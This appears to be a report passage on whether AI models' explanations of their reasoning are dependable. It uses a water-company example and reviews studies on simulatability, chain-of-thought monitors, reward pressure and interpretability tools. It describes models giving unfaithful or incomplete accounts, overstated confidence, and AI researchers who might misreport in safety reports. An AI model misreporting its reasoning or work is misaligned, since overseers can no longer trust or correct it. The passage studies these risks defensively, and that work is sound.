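The July 2026 amendment lets the AI Office obtain more information than developers choose to include. The Office can order companies to provide access to the AI systems it supervises directly, explain them and keep relevant records. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If Ana's bank built its loan system on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the system instead. Several EU countries had not yet appointed their authorities when the amendment took effect.

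## What dependable communication of reasoning would require

A regulator that orders a company to explain its AI system still has to decide whether the explanation is good enough to act on. A doctor reading a model's advice has the same problem, and so does a programmer reading an agent's description of its code.

A model's report of its reasoning is dependable for a given reader and decision if it meets the five conditions below. The list synthesizes the evidence on faithfulness, legibility, reliance and verification, and no institution has adopted it as a standard. Suppose an engineer at a water company asks a model whether to close a well, and the model recommends closing it because nitrate levels are rising. In each case below, the model's report fails one condition, so she cannot depend on it even if it does well on the others.

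1. **It reports what mattered to the result.** Nitrate levels really are rising, but the model would have recommended closure anyway, because its files included an email in which a manager asked for it. The engineer could discover this by deleting the email and asking again, but a clear and plausible report gives her no reason to try. She may spend a year reducing the nitrate and then get the same recommendation.
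2. **The reader can follow it.** The report gives the true grounds, but in chemists' shorthand. A chemist confirms that it contains no errors. The engineer still misses that the problem occurs only in spring, and closes the well all year.
3. **Its uncertainty is accurate.** Every reading in the report is correct, but the model states 99% confidence when recommendations like this one are right about 70% of the time. At 70%, she would have ordered another sample first.
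4. **The reader can find errors in it at a cost they can bear.** The model accurately states 90% confidence, but the recommendation rests on 400 laboratory readings that would take three months to repeat. One such recommendation in ten is wrong, and she cannot tell whether this is one of them. That may not matter if she can reopen the well next month, but it does if she is about to fill it with concrete.
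5. **All this holds on new cases and under training pressure.** The model's reports did well in last year's tests on inland wells. This well is near the sea, where salt matters more than nitrate. The developer has also retrained the model on engineers' ratings, which favoured short, confident reports.

These conditions require the model's report to give the factors that determined its answer, as an explanation of a loan refusal must, but they do not require a complete account of its internal computation. A reader who only needs a correct answer may need no explanation if a computer can check a proof of that answer.

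### Predicting what the model will do

If an explanation reports what mattered to a model's answer, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model will do when something changes. Researchers call this property simulatability. In a typical test, people or other AI models see a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predict the model's answer to an altered question. Researchers compare their accuracy with that of predictors who did not see the explanation.

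An explanation can be factually wrong and still help a reader predict a model's other answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the reader has predicted its answer correctly from a false explanation.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first such tests that isolated the effect of explanations. They used small neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Separate algorithms produced the explanations, such as a list of the words that most influenced the output. In one test, 32 undergraduates saw an input, the model's output and an altered input, and predicted the model's output for the altered input. They then repeated the predictions with an explanation of the original output. Half of the altered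 inputs left the output unchanged, and the model was wrong about half of the original examples, so students could not succeed by assuming that nothing would change or by working out the right answer.

Only one of the five types of explanation clearly helped in this test. It showed a similar example the model had learned and raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points from an average of 63%. Another type, which estimated how much each detail had influenced the prediction, helped with the income data. The study was small, so it could have missed modest benefits from the others. It also had no group that repeated the predictions without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains.

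Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system produced its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether a student would get the next prediction right. A combination of several explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations that language models write for their own answers. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite. On yes-or-no questions like these, people's inferences from the explanations matched the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But nobody made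 predictions without an explanation, so the study does not show how much the explanations contributed.

Later studies include that comparison. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases in health, business and ethics. In most of the datasets, the second case in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in one or two details, such as a patient's age. Five other AI models made the predictions.

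Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. But they also misled predictors, and depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

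Gains averaged 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues point out that this agrees with a 2025 study by Matton and colleagues, which found models less faithful on ethical questions.

The team also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families showed smaller drops. Predictors therefore got roughly nine-tenths of the benefit from an unrelated model's guess about the reasons for the answer. The remaining tenth is evidence that a model's own explanation contains information about itself that is missing from the unrelated model's, but this information accounts for little of the explanation's usefulness.

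Explanations can help people make these predictions too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations improved predictions by both people and AI judges on yes-or-no questions. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more of the answers without explanations. The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the question, for example by changing "all" to "some" or replacing a key term with a synonym.

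Simulatability is the most direct test of whether an explanation reports what mattered, but it covers only the changes that researchers think to make. It also works best when the model gives short answers and takes little compute to rerun. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions, so a good score on one test does not show that an explanation is faithful in general.

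### Stating what the evidence covers

Readers of a claim about a model's reasoning need to know which property the researchers tested and on what material. Many papers leave this unclear. Li and colleagues cite a survey by Barez and colleagues in which about a quarter of chain-of-thought papers treated visible reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable.

Li and colleagues propose attaching a short "licensing statement" to every such claim. It names the property claimed, the material examined (such as raw reasoning or a summary) and each link in the argument from the model's computation to the conclusion. It also marks each link as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed. The table shows their marks for the AI tutor that a university wants to audit for deference to authority.

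| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the tutor's computation to its chain of thought | Tested, unsupported | 73% of the chains examined mention the professor's opinion, but tests of internal activity did not establish that the text matches the computation |
| From the chain of thought to the answer | Assumed | Nobody has tested this; researchers could edit steps and see whether the answer changes |
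| From the chain of thought and answer to the monitor's verdict | Tested, supported | The monitor was right in 22 of 22 cases, compared with 50% for guessing |

A conclusion is justified if every link it needs is supported, and provisional if it relies on an assumed link. It is not justified if any link is unsupported, although the link may be unsupported only because the tests were inconclusive. Until someone runs the missing test, the university could therefore only provisionally treat the tutor's answers as based on its written reasoning.

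The marks can make weak evidence look strong. With 22 cases, the monitor's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as about 85%, and a rule that looked only at the tutor's answers did just as well. The full statement can include these details, but a reader who sees only the word "supported" would miss them. The example also does not cover whether students can follow the reasoning or whether the tutor's confidence is accurate, though a university could add both in the same format.

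The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts more weight on the reader's understanding. Its companion report on AI agents includes legibility among ten principles for managing risk. Under this principle, developers should present an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate steps in terms operators, users and affected outsiders can understand. The report distinguishes this from auditability, which requires only that someone can reconstruct what the agent did. It also describes a proposed format that combines a summary of the plan, each tool's inputs and outputs, and signs of whether the agent followed policy.

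This principle deals well with whether the reader can follow the account, but less well with whether the account is true. The companion report acknowledges that written reasoning may be unfaithful but gives no way to test whether it is. The water company's model could present a clear plan without mentioning the manager's email. Tool records might help by showing that the model had opened the email, but they would not show that the email decided the recommendation. The format proposed by Li and colleagues would expose that gap by requiring someone to mark the link from the computation to the summary as assumed.

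### What rewards do to explanations

Developers could try to meet the conditions by rewarding good explanations, but someone has to judge which ones are good. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations were. The ratings had almost no correlation with how well the explanations predicted the models' answers (0.012, where 1 would be a perfect match). Different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.388, so noisy ratings alone cannot explain the result. The researchers concluded that training on human approval might not make explanations more informative, but they did not train a model to test this.

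Such training could also make explanations worse. Suppose half of the reports from the water company's model are candid, mentioning the email and the model's uncertainty, and half are tidy, citing only the nitrate readings. Raters approve 60% of the candid reports and 80% of the tidy ones. If each round of training changes the odds in proportion to approval, the odds of a tidy report rise by a third per round. After ten rounds they are about 18 to 1, and roughly 95% of the reports leave out the email. Real training is less regular, but it also favors the less informative account whenever raters prefer it. Wen and colleagues saw a related effect when they rewarded models for convincing people, who then accepted more wrong answers.

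One response is to train only the final report and leave the chain of thought unsupervised, much as OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising its models' private reasoning. This leaves overseers with a text that no reward has directly shaped. In the example, the chain of thought might still mention the email after the reports no longer did. But the engineer sees only the report, and training still favours reports that please her. The same network writes both texts, so training on one could change the other. As Pachocki has warned, the two are also becoming harder to separate because models now reason while they communicate.

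Developers could instead reward explanations that a weaker model can check, as in prover-verifier games. This makes errors easier to find, but it lowers accuracy somewhat unless a second model rewrites the solutions to make them checkable. It also does little to ensure that an explanation reports what led the model to its conclusion. The nitrate readings are easy to check, so a report that cites only them would earn a high reward. Checkability is therefore a good target only when the reader needs a correct result and doesn't need to know the model's actual grounds.

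Developers can more directly reward a model for reporting those grounds. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a reward of 1 when an explanation mentions a factor that influenced the decision or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. This discourages a model from mentioning everything to be safe. But if a factor influences only 5 of 100 decisions, a model that never mentions it still gets 95% of the possible reward, so developers would need to include enough cases in which the factor matters.

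Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for chains of thought that help a second model predict its behaviour. They give the first model questions with and without a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion. The second model reads the chain of thought from the question with the cue and predicts the first model's answer to the question without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain to state the cue's influence correctly. Training then favours chains that led to correct predictions and discourages the others.

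This training improved a monitor's accuracy at detecting the influence of cues by 35 percentage points, but it improved predictions about more general changes to the question by only 2 points. The benefit also did not carry over from cues that favoured an option to cues that argued against one. The models seem to have learned mainly to report the kind of influence they were trained on, which is useful if developers know what to look for.

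The method also conflicts with the policy of leaving private reasoning alone, because it trains the chain of thought for a reader. If it works, the chain becomes more informative about the influences in the training set, but an overseer has less reason to treat it as untouched by training, including where it concerns other influences.

### Checking explanations against internal evidence

Auditors could avoid relying on the model's account by examining its internal activity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether current tools are good enough, using unexpected behaviour that arose without any planted hint. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing this calculation:

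result = (random fraction from 0 up to 1 × max, rounded down) + min

With max = 10 and min = 2, the result can be any whole number from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, so the original names were apparently causing the error.

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits like this one would change a model's behaviour. They gave it either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools that translate or label internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

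The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. In earlier tests, such tools had helped auditors find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those quirks often involve ideas that are absent from the prompt, so they are easier to notice than an ordinary word that happens to mislead.

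In this experiment, the predictor could read the model's activity but not change it. Interventions can provide stronger evidence, and the simplest is to edit the prompt and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars, so it is currently a better way to check many explanations than reading internal activity.

Some questions can't be checked this simply, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Internal evidence would be most valuable for these questions, but the tools have failed on easier ones, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting them here.

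The team also trained models on the results of its investigations. The models became better at predicting whether a specific edit would change their own behaviour, even on new kinds of prompts. Training them to write open-ended explanations was less successful. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

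### Three cases

The table applies the conditions to three uses of AI. The entries are judgements about what is possible with current methods.

| Condition | Medical recommendation from a patient's recorded details | Large code change by an agent | Safety report by an AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what mattered | Partly: the clinic can test altered cases | Partly: reviewers can test what the code does more easily than why the agent wrote it | No |
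| Reader can follow it | Yes | Partly, if the agent divides and describes the change well | Partly |
| Accurate uncertainty | Yes, where the clinic learns the outcomes | Partly | No |
| Errors affordable to find | Partly | Yes for behaviour that tests cover, otherwise partly | Partly: reviewers can check results more easily than omissions |
| Holds on new cases and after training | Only if the clinic keeps testing | Only if the developers keep testing | Not yet shown |

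Suppose a model recommends heart tests for a patient from a dozen recorded details, and its explanation lists the patient's age as the deciding factor. The clinic can test this by changing the age and running the model again, and can do the same for hundreds of past patients before any doctor relies on the explanations. The strong average gain on diabetes records suggests that useful explanations are possible for such decisions, although those tests used standard datasets and AI predictors, not doctors treating patients.

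An average score can hide the kinds of cases in which explanations are more likely to mislead. In breast cancer records, Mayne and colleagues found that an explanation was 1.83 times as likely to mislead every predictor when the second patient differed from the first in whether they had received radiation therapy. A clinic would want results for each important detail as well as an overall score.

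The clinic can check the model's confidence against later diagnoses if it also follows some patients the model did not refer. Otherwise, it would never learn about the cases the model missed. The clinic would need to repeat these tests when the developer retrains the model or the mix of patients changes. Hundreds of pages of free-text notes, like long bank statements, would contain too many details for the clinic to vary.

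Reviewers of a large code change have an advantage over doctors because they can run the program. Running it makes Gemma's wrong description of the random number range easy to catch, and nobody needs to know why the model made the mistake. Reviewers can also apply simulatability to the code by reading the agent's description, predicting what the program will do with a new input, and then running it. If the predictions keep failing, the description is wrong or unclear.

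Reviewers could find errors more easily if agents reported their uncertainty accurately. Suppose an agent changes 300 files, six of which contain faults, and a reviewer has time to read 30. A random selection would include 0.6 faulty files on average. If the agent marks the 30 files it is least confident about, those might include four of the faulty ones. This works only if the agent's confidence is lower for files that are more likely to contain faults, which developers can measure by recording where faults later turn up.

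Security claims are harder to check, because ordinary tests may never trigger the fault and AI judges can be fooled, as they were by DeepSeek-14B's claim about null characters. Li and colleagues point out that once AI monitors may exceed human experts, agreement with those experts can no longer show that the monitors are reliable. Evidence must then come from other sources, such as tests of whether a reported flaw can be exploited.

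The safety report is the hardest case. Suppose an AI researcher spends three weeks testing a new training method and reports that it makes a model less deceptive. The company will use the report to decide whether to release the model. Its safety team can rerun the analysis and inspect the data, which would catch many errors in the results. But the conclusion also depended on which experiments the AI researcher chose, which it abandoned and how it classified ambiguous behaviour. To test the simulatability of an explanation of those choices, the team would have to change an early finding and repeat the three weeks of work many times.

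The team would also struggle to check the report's confidence. To check the AI researcher's claim of 90% confidence, the team would need many similar reports whose conclusions later proved right or wrong, and there may be hardly any for new safety methods. If the developer trains research agents by rewarding them when reviewers accept their reports, the agents are under the same pressure as the water company's model, with more at stake. Mayne and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how a model's faithfulness in ordinary tasks relates to its faithfulness when it has a reason to misreport.

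The company can still use such a report if it separates the parts it can check from the parts it cannot. It could require the AI researcher to run experiments on a system that automatically records every attempt, including abandoned ones. A separate team could then choose the most important experiments and repeat them without first reading the AI researcher's interpretation. If the results hold up, they are evidence about the training method whatever the AI researcher's reasons were. Repeating the experiments would not support the AI researcher's judgement that no more are needed, so the safety team would have to make that decision itself.
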